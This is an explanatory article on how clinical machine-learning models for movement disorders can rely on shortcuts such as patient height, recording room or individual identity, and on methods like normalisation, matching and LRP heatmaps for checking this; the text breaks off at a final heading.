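# Checking clinical machine-learning models for shortcuts such as patient height

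## What a shortcut is and how it enters a clinical video model

A clinical machine-learning model is a program that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or a severity score, from recorded data. It learns its rule from examples for which developers already know the right answer, called the label. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels. For movement disorders the data are often video, since neurologists judge tremor, slowness and unsteady walking largely by eye and commonly film the examination. *Video‐Based Data‐Driven Models for Diagnosing Movement Disorders* (Martínez‐García‐Peña, Koens and colleagues, 2025) analysed 144 studies of such models, most of them on Parkinson's disease. Many had fewer than fifty patients, and a few had five or fewer.

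Training optimises a model only to match the labels. If the patients in a collection are taller than the healthy volunteers, or were filmed with a different camera, a model can score well by using those differences while making little use of signs of the disease. A *shortcut* is a pattern that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

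Most shortcuts come from a *confounder*, an attribute such as height, age or recording site that is associated with both the model's input and the label but is not the condition of interest. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, uses age as the example. If the patients in a study are much older than the controls, the model may become a good detector of age. A confounder in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it and the association does not hold in other data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes this in causal terms, with the model capturing a correlation induced by the confounder instead of the causal mechanism behind the label.

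### Readable, used, harmful

Researchers can sometimes recover a patient's age or sex from a model's internal values, but this does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. It takes separate evidence to show that an attribute can be read from the data, that the model uses it, and that this use does harm.

Readability is the easiest to establish. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines those numbers using learned weights to produce the prediction. Probing means training a small new model on the same numbers to predict something else, such as sex. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the new model learns its own weights, so its success shows that the information is present but not whether the original last layer uses it. They illustrate this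 with objects whose colour and shape depend on different combinations of the same two measurements. The measurements are enough to predict either property, but knowing an object's shape doesn't help predict its colour.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured readability and use separately on 230,697 chest X-rays. Sex was highly readable, with an AUROC of 0.942. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then subtracted the part of each image's numbers that tracked sex and retrained the classifiers that detect findings in the chest. The classifiers' AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.018, the largest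 drop among the 24 attributes. The subtraction removes only linear traces, and a more flexible model could still recover sex afterwards, so the result covers only linear use. The researchers repeated the test with non-linear removal for five of the attributes and got the same ranking.

A model's use of a patient characteristic need not be harmful either. Breast cancer is more common in women, and Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that removing such information from a model may make it perform worse. Using it becomes harmful when the association in the training data does not hold where the model is used, and the harm is likely to fall on atypical patients, such as a man with breast cancer. Brown and colleagues compared models that detect fluid around the lungs. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient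 age in models trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in models trained on data in which the researchers had made the patients with fluid about eleven years older than the rest. A probe for age could not have told these two groups of models apart, because age could be predicted about equally well from all of them, with an average error of around nine years.

### From the camera to the score

Most video models work in stages, and irrelevant information can enter at each one. *Detecting the symptoms of Parkinson's disease with non-standard video* (2024) is a useful example because its footage comes from ordinary clinical conditions. The study filmed 28 people with Parkinson's disease at four American hospitals. Each participant performed short movement tests six times over a few hours as their medication took effect. Neurologists scored each session from 0 to 4 for overall symptoms, and the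 model had to separate sessions scored 0 from the rest.

Shortcuts can first enter when the videos are recorded. Staff held smartphones and had no instructions about distance or angle. The resolution ranged from 854 × 480 to 1920 × 1080 pixels, and clinicians were often in the picture. These differences are fairly harmless if they are random, but they become confounders if they correlate with the label. This could happen if one hospital had both sharper phone cameras and sicker patients, or if examiners stood closer to people who might fall.

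The next step determines how much of the scene reaches the model. In 12.5% of the studies that Martínez‐García‐Peña and colleagues reviewed, the model processes the pixels directly, including those that show the wallpaper, the hospital gown and the examiner's arm. The other 87.5% begin with pose estimation, software that finds the positions of body joints in each video frame. Each joint position is called a keypoint and has coordinates in the image or in space. Pose estimation discards the room and most of the clothing, but it keeps body proportions and, where the coordinates are in pixels, some information about how close the camera was.

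The tracking software's mistakes can carry information too. The Parkinson's researchers noticed that their software tracked the large movements of touching finger to nose better than the turning of an outstretched hand, where single frames were badly blurred. A clinic with a darker room or a poorer camera would presumably produce more such errors, and a classifier could pick up on the resulting jitter. The researchers also had to mark by hand which person in view was the patient, because otherwise the examiner's joint positions could end up in the patient's data.

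From the keypoints, researchers compute features such as joint angles, speeds, rhythm and pauses. They can remove many potential shortcuts at this stage by normalisation, which means rescaling or shifting coordinates to make people comparable. The Parkinson's team measured every keypoint relative to the hip on the same side, which removes the person's position in the picture, and divided each signal by its own maximum, which removes overall size. They acknowledge that this makes abnormally small movements harder to detect, and those may matter for tremor. Without normalisation, the patient's height carries over into the features. Clip length can also affect any feature that counts frames.

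The classifier then combines the features into a prediction. In the same study, the researchers computed more than 700 features from each of 72 signals, or over 50,000 per video, and an automatic procedure kept 13 of them. With that many features and only 28 people, some features will match the labels by luck or through a confounder, and a selection procedure that uses only features and labels cannot distinguish these from signs of disease.

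Local habits enter at the last stage, the score, which is usually a threshold on the classifier's output. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026), on children with involuntary movements, designs its pose and feature stages to describe movement in much the same way at every site, and its later stages to adapt to each site's prevalence, annotation culture, video quality and recording context. This is sensible calibration for a hospital with its own labelled examples, but a model may also absorb these local differences without anyone intending it. It may absorb differences in the labels too, since neurologists differ in how they score, and the Parkinson's researchers did not measure how far their neurologists agreed.

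### An invented example: the room

In a hypothetical study of 100 patients and 100 healthy controls, staff film most of the patients in room A, beside the neurology ward, and most of the controls in room B.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 |
| Controls | 10 | 90 |

A model that uses only the wallpaper, and answers "patient" for room A, correctly classifies 90 patients and 90 controls, which is 180 of 200, or 90%. Then the clinic moves all its filming to room A. The model now answers "patient" every time, so if half the people are patients, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

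A model can learn a shortcut even when the videos also show a real sign of disease. Suppose that slowing of the hand gives the right answer for 80% of patients and 80% of controls, whichever room they are in. For someone in room A whose hand does not slow, the room multiplies the odds of disease by 9 (90% against 10%) and the hand divides them by 4 (20% against 80%). The odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of "patient", a probability of about 69%. By the same arithmetic, someone in room B whose hand does slow is probably a control. The best yes-or-no answer therefore follows the room whenever the two disagree, so a correctly trained model can reach the highest possible accuracy on these data without using the hand.

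Comparing people inside one room exposes the problem, because the model calls all ten controls in room A patients. *Seeing Seizures* (2026), a study of models that detect seizures in videos of rodents, builds this comparison into its data by pairing each seizure clip with a normal clip from the same recording session, so that the animal's appearance, the camera angle and the lighting match. The researchers also cropped the video to the cage and showed that a model given one still frame failed. They still list cues that could remain, such as displaced bedding or the movement habits of animals that seize often. They think proof would require stricter tests, such as erasing the animal and training on the empty cage, or shuffling the order of the frames.

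### Why an ordinary held-out test misses it

Developers normally train a model on part of the data and report its accuracy on the rest. This exposes a model that has memorised its examples, but not the wallpaper model. A random fifth of the invented study would contain about 18 patients and 2 controls from room A, and 2 patients and 18 controls from room B, so the model would score about 90% again. Random splitting copies the bias into the test set, a fault that Glocker and colleagues also find in earlier studies of chest X-rays.

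Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Sorting by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have worked on the original data, so no test on data of the same kind can show which rule the network learned.

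A held-out test fails in a simpler way when clips of the same person appear in both the training and test sets. The model can then recognise the face, the jumper or the walk and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that person. Keeping all of a patient's clips in the same set prevents this. *Detecting the symptoms of Parkinson’s disease with non-standard video* split its 266 finger-to-nose videos this way, with 80% of the 28 people in the training set and the rest in the validation set. The AUROC of 0.94 on the validation set is impressive, but that set contained only five or six people. The researchers did not cross-validate across the four hospitals, so a pattern specific to one hospital could have helped the model in both training and validation.

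Splitting the data by patient does not stop a model from using the room as a shortcut. The 90% figure above already assumes that no participant appears twice. To test whether a model relies on the room, developers need recordings in which room and diagnosis are not correlated, or recordings from a new location.

### Inspecting the features, and asking a clinician

New recordings are expensive, so many researchers instead examine what the model relies on. Feature importance is any measure of how much a model's output or accuracy depends on a given input feature; permutation importance and SHAP are two common versions. For a model that takes in pixels, the counterpart is a heatmap, which shows which parts of the picture contributed most. A clinician can judge whether the disease would affect those features or parts of the body in that way during the test, and may also know of possible shortcuts,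 such as one ward filming its patients in gowns. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* notes that domain experts have no means of checking the reasoning of black-box models.

It can be hard to judge whether a feature is a shortcut. Of the 13 features in the Parkinson's model, seven came from the shoulder, more than the researchers had expected in a test that mainly involves the elbow. They suggest that their procedure, which deleted features that closely tracked one another, may have kept shoulder features in place of similar elbow features. Or participants may have moved the shoulder more to compensate for reduced elbow movement, which would be a real sign of disease. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither, and a difference between the hospitals would fit the ranking just as well.

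Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of its questioners.) The review covered 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. It gives no figure for how many studies test for shortcuts, and 37 in 173 is not that rate, because the 37 are about methods for detecting or mitigating shortcuts. The review concerns medical images in general, and researchers who film movement may have different habits. But when a paper on a clinical model does not mention shortcuts, the most likely reason is that nobody tested for them.

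## Patient height: what happened when it was removed from walking data

The skeleton produced by pose estimation still contains information about a person's height, such as leg length. *The Paradox of Motion* (Cătrună, Cosma and Rădoi, 2024) measured how well gait recognition models, which identify people by the way they walk, perform without that information. The study did not involve disease, and the size of the effect will not carry over to the clinic, because height always helps to tell people apart but helps with a diagnosis only if patients and controls differ in height. The methods are still useful for clinical models, many of which start from the same kind of skeleton.

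### Scaling and centring a skeleton

Each walking sequence was a series of skeletons with 18 joints, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The researchers trained three models to convert each sequence into a list of numbers, and matched the sequence to the known person whose list was closest. GaitGraph treats the joints as a network connected through space and time. GaitFormer tracks how the skeleton changes from frame to frame and has no built-in information about which joints are connected. GaitPT combines joints into limbs, and limbs into larger regions of the body.

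The models learned from two datasets, CASIA-B and GREW. For CASIA-B, synchronised cameras recorded each walk from several angles in a controlled setting. GREW comes from surveillance cameras that filmed people walking in everyday surroundings.

The researchers removed height by dividing the coordinates by the skeleton's height (scaling), and removed position by subtracting the pelvis coordinates (translation), which centres the skeleton. For each step, they used either the middle frame's values for the whole sequence or each frame's own values. In the table, (x, y) is a joint's position in frame j, H(j) and P(j) are the skeleton's height and pelvis position in that frame, and m is the middle frame. The percentages are the share of sequences identified correctly, averaged over the three models.

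| Change to the coordinates | Formula | CASIA-B | GREW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constants for everyone | all information kept | 67–69% | 20–24% |
| Scale once | (x, y) / H(m) | 65% | 20% |
| Scale every frame | (x, y) / H(j) | 55% | 20% |
| Centre once | (x, y) − P(m) | 65% | 21% |
| Centre every frame | (x, y) − P(j) | 50% | 21% |
| Centre once, scale once | ((x, y) − P(m)) / H(m) | 66% | 20% |
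| Centre once, scale every frame | ((x, y) − P(m)) / H(j) | 56% | 20% |
| Centre every frame, scale once | ((x, y) − P(j)) / H(m) | 43% | 20% |
| Centre and scale every frame | ((x, y) − P(j)) / H(j) | 43% | 20% |

### Did the models lose height or movement?

Cătrună, Cosma and Rădoi concluded that removing height markedly lowers accuracy and that skeleton-based models rely heavily on appearance, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Scaling each sequence once gives everyone the same height and leaves their movement unchanged, and it lowered accuracy on CASIA-B by only two to three and a half points. When the researchers also centred the sequence once, accuracy was 66%, a point or two below the models that had all the information. GaitGraph improved with this treatment, from between 65% and 68% to 76%.

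Scaling every frame does much more damage, but it also removes more than height. A walking skeleton is shortest when the legs are apart and tallest when one leg passes the other, and it grows as the person approaches the camera. Dividing each frame by its own height removes these real changes and can also add false movement. Suppose the pelvis is 600 pixels from the left edge of the image and the skeleton is 200 pixels tall, giving a scaled position of 3.00. If the software misplaces an ankle in the next frame and measures the skeleton as 194 pixels tall, the scaled position becomes 3.09, and the pelvis appears to have moved sideways by almost a tenth of the person's height.

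The last two rows of the table show that when every frame was centred to hold the pelvis still, scaling every frame did no more harm than scaling once. Both kinds of scaling remove height, so most of the ten-point loss from frame-by-frame scaling probably came from disturbing the person's path across the picture.

Centring every frame caused the largest single loss, at 50%. The researchers offer two explanations: the models lost the location cues that helped them match one camera's view with another's, or they lost the direction of walking. They prefer the first because the way the skeleton faces still shows the direction. But centring only once also removes the general location, and that caused a loss of only two to four points. The rest of the loss must come from what only frame-by-frame centring removes, which is the pelvis's speed, path, and rise and fall. Some of that movement is gait,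 but some may be an artefact of a laboratory where everyone walks the same route past the same cameras, as the researchers suspect of CASIA-B.

There is some evidence for their view of height, since some models evidently do use it when they have little other information. With every frame already centred, a single scaling step lowered accuracy further, from 50% to 43%. GaitFormer fell from 33% to 23%, while GaitGraph barely changed.

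The researchers retrained the models after each change, and all these figures come from the retrained models. A small drop in performance therefore shows that a model can perform nearly as well without height, but it doesn't rule out that the original model used height, since the retrained one may have learned a substitute.

On GREW, the average accuracies in the table differ by only about four points, although that is nearly a fifth of the best accuracy. Cătrună and colleagues think that footage from everyday settings may force models to use movement. Another explanation is that surveillance cameras film people at many different distances, so a skeleton's height in pixels is a poor guide to the person's real height, and removing it takes away little information. GaitFormer also distorts the averages. It scored about 17% on GREW with one method that keeps all the information and about 8%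 without height. Losing height doesn't explain the drop, because the model also scored about 8% with another method that keeps height and only divides everyone's coordinates by the same constant. The cause may be the range of numbers that the model received in training.

### Recognising someone from one pose

The researchers also built a model that takes one skeleton at a time as input, so it cannot use movement. Given only the middle pose of each CASIA-B sequence, it identified the person 30% of the time. Dividing by height reduced this to 21%, and centring on the pelvis reduced it to 13%, so the person's position in the picture was apparently more useful than their height. Even 13% was much better than chance, which the researchers attribute to remaining information such as limb proportions.

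When Cătrună and colleagues ran the model on every pose in the sequence and averaged the results, accuracy rose to 57%. On GREW, the averaged version reached 28%, higher than GaitGraph and GaitFormer, which use the whole movement. The best skeleton-based system scored about 82.5% on CASIA-B, and from the gap between that and 57%, they infer that gait accounts for only about 30% of the information that identifies people in that dataset.

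That inference works only if the averaged poses behind the 57% accuracy contain no information about gait, and they probably contain some. Poses from a whole sequence include the moments when the legs are furthest apart, the knee is most bent and the arm is furthest forward. Averaging loses the order of the poses but keeps traces of stride length and arm swing. It also reduces pose-estimation errors, which would raise accuracy even without gait information. The researchers could have separated these effects by averaging only poses from the same moment of the stride, or poses of the person standing still. The 30% accuracy from a single pose is better evidence that a skeleton identifies people without movement, though a single pose can still show a long stride or a stoop.

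### How normalisation can remove a height effect or create one

Clinical researchers commonly divide by body size because a camera makes near things look large. In a simple camera model,

pixel size = f × real size / distance,

where f is a constant of the camera, in pixels. With f = 1000 and a distance of 4 metres, a person of 1.80 m is 450 pixels tall and a person of 1.60 m is 400 pixels tall. If the taller person steps back to 4.5 metres, he or she is 400 pixels tall too. Raw pixels therefore mix height with distance, and dividing a movement by the person's own height in pixels cancels the distance.

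Whether it also handles height correctly depends on how the movement varies with height. Suppose both people are at 4 metres and swing a wrist as they walk. The table compares a swing of 0.30 m for both with a swing of one-sixth of each person's height.

| | 1.80 m person | 1.60 m person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal swing, in pixels | 75 | 75 |
| Equal swing, divided by height | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| Proportional swing, in pixels | 75 | 67 |
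| Proportional swing, divided by height | 0.167 | 0.167 |

If swing is proportional to height, normalisation removes a difference due only to body size. But if swing does not depend on height, normalisation creates a 12.5% difference between two people who moved identically. In a study with short controls and tall patients, this false difference would look like reduced arm swing in the patients, a recognised sign of Parkinson's disease.

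Once measurements are in metres, researchers can avoid assuming either relationship by plotting the movement against height among the controls, fitting a line, and using each patient's distance from that line. The line's slope measures how much further taller people swing their arms, and it can be zero. Fitting the line well requires enough controls of different heights, which many of these studies don't have.

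Subtracting the pelvis position cannot replace scaling. *Toward Automation of Motor Assessments in Stroke* places every keypoint relative to the pelvis and lists body size and zoom among the differences this accounts for. But subtraction alone would leave the taller person in the example 450 pixels tall, so any correction for size must come from something else, such as the three-dimensional body model the study uses.

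Spann, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting on the Right Foot*, compared 43 people with Parkinson's disease, 60 with ataxia (a group of disorders that affect coordination) and 52 controls. Each person walked down a corridor towards or away from the camera, so the researchers had to correct their measurements for distance. They divided wrist movement by shoulder width, the gap between the knees by waist width, and foot height by body height.

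The knee measurement separated the Parkinson's group from both other groups, with p-values below one in a billion, but did not separate ataxia from controls. That may be a real feature of Parkinson's disease. But the Parkinson's videos came from two medical centres and the ataxia and control videos from a different set of clinical sites, so a difference in camera position or body build between the sites could produce the same pattern. The foot measurement gives some reason for caution, because it indicated that people with Parkinson's disease lift their feet higher than the others, while the same paper lists dragging feet among the signs of the disease. The researchers do not report a check for height.

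### Height in the movement itself

Normalising the skeleton cannot remove the effects of height on how people move. In *One Small Step for a Man*, Riaz, Vögele and colleagues (2015) estimated height without a camera, using sensors on the chest, lower back, wrist and ankle of 26 adults. They trained a model to sort people into three height groups (up to 170 cm, between 170 and 180 cm, and 180 cm or more) from 50 features of the accelerations and rotations in a single step. For people whose steps were not in the training data, accuracy ranged from 68% with the ankle sensor to 84% with the lower-back sensor.

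The height-group result is weaker evidence for height than it seems. All eight people in the shortest group were women, and they were about eleven years older on average than the people in the other two groups, so a model that detected sex or age could have achieved much of the same accuracy. When the researchers estimated height in centimetres instead, the typical error was 9.14 cm. Participants' heights had a standard deviation of 10.2 cm, so guessing the average for everyone would have been only slightly worse.

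The researchers tested men and women separately, and accuracy was above 90% in most cases. But for that test they put steps from the same person in both the training and test data, so the model could have recognised the individual. The study shows that one step carries information related to height, but not how much of that information is independent of sex and age.

In *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,414 adults with a depth camera, which measures distance as well as taking a picture. At the same treadmill speed, women took 100.8 steps a minute with a stride of 0.99 m, and men took 94.4 with a stride of 1.06 m. Shorter legs would have this effect, although the comparison is between sexes and does not isolate height. A model that receives only the timing of the steps can therefore pick up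 some information about body size. *Video-Based Gait Assessment Using Machine Learning to Classify Age and Sex* reports that simple models can also recover sex from ordinary video, with an AUROC of roughly 0.80 to 0.90.

Deleting height from a list of features is also not enough, because a model can largely infer height from leg length. In *OptiGait-LGBM* (2025), a study of recognising people across different cameras, height had a correlation of 0.94 with leg length and 0.69 with upper-arm length.

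### Direct checks for height

The easiest check is to predict the diagnosis from height alone, without the video. If patients average 1.68 m and controls 1.74 m, with a standard deviation of 9 cm and a normal distribution in each group, height alone gives an AUROC of about 0.68. A video model's score of 0.70 on the same people would then be very weak evidence that it detects anything beyond height. A model that scores 0.95 must be using something else as well, though height may still contribute.

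Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, ran a broader version of this check on a widely used public dataset. It contains recordings from pressure sensors under the feet of 63 people: 16 controls, 15 with Parkinson's disease, 19 with Huntington's disease and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). A model that used 37 features of their walking rhythm to separate the four groups reached an average AUROC of 0.832. A model that used only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index (BMI) reached 0.812, a difference well within chance. Height was one of five variables, so its separate contribution is unknown.

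Wang and colleagues nearly missed how well the five variables performed because they first used a random forest, the type of model that had worked best for the gait features. A random forest splits people into groups at thresholds, which is a coarse way to use one to five measurements from 63 people. A simple linear model did better, and the difference was large enough to change one of their conclusions. Researchers who run this check should consider the same range of methods for the height-only model as for the video model.

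Equal accuracy does not prove that the gait model uses body size, because two models can reach the same accuracy with different information. A more specific check is to correlate the model's score with height separately among the patients and among the controls. Across the whole sample, the score will correlate with height if patients are shorter and the model detects the disease. Within the patients alone, a model that ignores height should give similar scores to tall and short people who are equally ill. Older patients may be both shorter and more severely affected, so the comparison needs to account for age and severity. Small studies will also miss many weaker correlations, because with 20 patients a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

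To remove the height difference from the data, researchers pair each patient with a control of similar height, drop everyone without a match, and repeat the analysis. Wang and colleagues matched people by age, the variable that worried them most. They first removed nine features that mainly reflect walking speed, and the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.755. They then formed sets of four people, one from each diagnostic group, all within ten years of age of each other. The AUROC fell to 0.585, not far above guessing.

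Matching left only 28 of the 63 people, seven per group, so some of that fall may be due to the small sample. Huntington's disease was the exception in the wider audit. Adjustment barely changed how well the model recognised it (0.812 before and 0.804 after), and the features it relied on described irregular steps, as a neurologist would expect.

Researchers can also change a patient's height on the computer. Multiplying every joint's distance from the pelvis by 1.125 turns a 1.60 m skeleton into a 1.80 m one with the same joint angles and timing. They can then feed both versions to the finished model and compare the scores. Unlike retraining, this tests whether the existing model uses size. A change in the score could still mean that the model is sensitive to distance from the camera, since a nearer person also looks larger. If the software already divides by height, the score should not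 change, which confirms that the normalisation works but does not show whether the model uses height-related timing.

Gabet and colleagues used a different approach, suited to a large sample. They predicted thousands of health measurements from age, BMI, height and the amount of fat around the organs, with and without gait, and analyzed men and women separately. Adding gait improved some predictions in all 18 body systems in men and in 17 in women. This is good evidence that the recordings contain information beyond those four numbers. It is less clear that the extra information is about movement, because a three-dimensional skeleton also contains shoulder width and limb proportions, which the four numbers do not fully describe.

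The same study also predicted diagnoses such as depression and diabetes. For these predictions, the researchers list adjustments for age, BMI and organ fat, but not height. Readers therefore cannot tell how much height affected the results, though the effect may be small.

Researchers can do some checks for shortcuts before training a model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that examines a dataset and ranks its attributes by their risk of becoming shortcuts. Its developers tried it on images, text and spreadsheets. Height in a table of participants would be an obvious attribute to check this way.

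### When height is a legitimate predictor

Whether a model should use height is a separate question from whether it does. *Confounder control in biomedicine necessitates conceptual considerations beyond statistical evaluations*, by Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, examines a similar problem in predicting hand grip strength from brain scans. The scans came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model learned from the grey matter volume of different brain regions in 22,276 people, and its predictions for 5,570 others had a correlation of 0.64 with measured strength. When the researchers used linear regression to remove the effects of sex and age from the brain measurements, the correlation fell to 0.08. Switching to another type of brain measurement, or to another learning algorithm, lowered it from 0.64 to only 0.58.

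Most of what the model had found in the brain thus reflected sex and age. Whether that is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Men are stronger on average almost everywhere, so a model that uses sex will still predict grip strength in new groups of people, and by the definition used here sex is not a shortcut. But the 0.64 would be very misleading as evidence that brain structure determines strength. And anyone who needs only a rough estimate of strength can get it from a person's sex and age, without a brain scan.

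Komeyer and colleagues propose judging each possible confounder on two separate scales: how strongly it correlates with the outcome, and how closely its biology relates to the research question. For example, length of the working week correlated more strongly with grip strength (0.25) than age did (0.16). The researchers would still rather adjust for age, because ageing affects both brain and muscle, while working hours have no direct biological connection with either. They accept that placing confounders in the middle of the biological scale takes judgement.

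Height would rank high on both scales for grip strength. In *Rare genetic variants impact muscle strength*, adjusting for standing height greatly changed the number of genetic findings, while also adjusting for BMI or body fat made almost no difference. *International norms for adult handgrip strength*, which pools data on 2.4 million adults, gives both absolute norms and norms adjusted for body size. Absolute strength affects whether someone can lift a heavy pan, while adjusted strength is a fairer guide to whether a small person is weak for their build.

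Diagnosis from walking video is different. If the patients in a study are shorter than the controls, the researchers most likely recruited more women or older people as patients, and another clinic may have the opposite mix. Height can still be useful as a separate, visible input, for example to judge whether a stride of 1.1 m is short for a particular person.

Walking speed is harder to classify because Parkinson's disease itself makes people walk slowly. Wang and colleagues treat speed as a confounder. In a second dataset of 110 participants, speed alone separated people with Parkinson's from controls with an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.828 for the full gait model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Removing everything related to speed also removes information about the disease, a danger that Komeyer and colleagues describe for adjustment in general.

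Even height has this problem to some extent when it is measured from the video. A person with Parkinson's disease who stoops measures shorter, and dividing by that shorter height makes every movement look larger. If someone 1.80 m tall stoops to 1.65 m, a wrist swing of 0.30 m rises from 0.167 to 0.182 of body height, which would hide part of a real reduction in arm swing. Using the height from the medical record avoids this if the researchers also know how far the patient stood from the camera.

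## Laboratory gait data: models that recognise the person or the laboratory

Many gait laboratories measure walking without ordinary video. A force plate, a sensor set into the floor, records how hard the foot pushes downwards, forwards or backwards, and sideways. In motion capture, infrared cameras track reflective markers on the skin, and software calculates the joint angles. The model receives no images of the wallpaper, clothes or examiner, so it can't use them as shortcuts. But the movement data still contain information about the person's identity, sex and age, and about the laboratory where they were measured.

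Much of the evidence for this comes from heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a network's score among its inputs.

### How LRP divides a score

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. LRP works through the same network backwards. It starts from the score for one class, before the network turns its scores into probabilities, and each unit shares the relevance it receives among its own inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, give the basic rule:

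R(i←j) = z(i, j) / z(j) × R(j)

Here R(j) is the relevance that unit j has to share, z(i, j) is input i multiplied by its weight, and z(j) is the sum of all the contributions to unit j. An input that feeds several units adds up the shares it gets from each. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the original score. (If a unit also adds a constant, the constant takes a share of its own.)

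Suppose a tiny network receives a push-off force of 2 and a sideways force of 1, in arbitrary units. Unit A gives both forces a weight of 1 and computes 2 + 1 = 3. Unit B gives them weights of 2 and −1 and computes 4 − 1 = 3. The output is twice A's value plus B's value, or 6 + 3 = 9. Tracing the output back therefore assigns 6 to A and 3 to B, and each amount is then divided between the two forces.

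| | Relevance to share | To push-off force | To sideways force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 6 × 2/3 = 4 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 |
| Unit B | 3 | 3 × 4/3 = 4 | 3 × (−1/3) = −1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The push-off force accounts for 8 of the 9 points. The −1 means that the sideways force, acting through unit B, counted against this class.

Under this rule, an input with the value zero gets no relevance, however large its weight, because it contributes nothing to the sum. Researchers usually rescale their measurements first, so their choice of zero point partly determines which parts of the heatmap stand out. If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z(j) is close to zero and the shares become very large. A common variant adds a small constant to z(j) to prevent this.

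### Identifying people from their steps

Horst and colleagues recorded 57 healthy adults, with an average age of 23, who each walked ten metres barefoot 20 times in a single session. The researchers divided the forces by body weight and stretched or compressed each stride to the same number of time points. They then trained several kinds of model to identify the walker and tested them on walks left out of the training data.

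Guessing would identify the right person less than 2% of the time. From the forces alone, a linear support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, was right every time, a convolutional network was right 99.1% of the time, and a small network with 64 units in each hidden layer was right 88.3% of the time. With the full set of lower-body joint angles, every model listed in the main results scored at least 99.9%.

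The heatmaps marked different features for different people. For one participant, the most relevant features included the extension of each ankle near the end of that foot's time on the ground, and the vertical force at the same moment. For another, the most relevant feature was the sideways force about a tenth of the way through the stride, and for a third, the flexion of the ankle while the foot was in the air. The models usually relied on several features at once, often at matching moments on the left and right, and the heatmaps for different kinds of model mostly highlighted the same features. This is reasonable evidence that the models had learned something about how each person walked rather than picking out stray values.

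Some accurate models produced less stable heatmaps than others. One linear model identified the walker in 95.4% of walks from the forces, but its relevance values varied greatly between walks by the same person. Their coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the average, was 4.31, compared with 0.30 for the convolutional network. The linear model's accuracy also fell quickly when the researchers added noise. A clinician shown only one of its heatmaps could easily read meaning into a detail that would be missing from the heatmap of the next walk.

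The single session also makes it harder to separate a person's gait from the circumstances of one day. A slightly misplaced marker would distort the joint angles in much the same way in all 20 walks, and a model could learn the distortion. Misplaced markers can't explain the results from the force plates, which don't use them, but a person's speed or tiredness that day could affect both the joint angles and the force measurements. Horst and colleagues suggest that an unusual push-off might be an early sign of a complaint. All their participants were healthy and nobody followed them up, so this is speculation.

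Later work has identified people in larger groups. *Recognition of Human Gait Under Asymmetric Loading* (Derlatka, 2026) used ground forces from 215 people and 7,351 gait cycles to test recognition when loads disturb the walker's gait. Accuracy ranged from 98.55% to 99.8%, depending on the scenario. Most clinical gait studies have far fewer patients to tell apart, so a model that sees the same patient in training and testing can probably recognise that patient from the forces alone.

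### Reading sex and age from the forces

In *Explaining Automated Gender Classification from Human Gait*, Horst, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2022) trained a network on force recordings from 34 women and 28 men, all healthy. It identified their sex correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 54.8% for always answering "female". In *Explaining Machine Learning Models for Age Classification in Human Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2022) used a network to sort healthy adults into three age groups. Its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 37.3% for always choosing the largest group. It distinguished people under 40 from those over 64 well, but was least accurate on the group in between.

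Both studies used five recordings per person, and neither reports whether each person's recordings were all in the training data or all in the test data, so some of the accuracy could come from recognising individuals. Even so, the age result matters for clinical studies that compare elderly patients with young volunteers, because those are the two age groups the network separated most accurately.

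### Checking a heatmap against a test and a clinician

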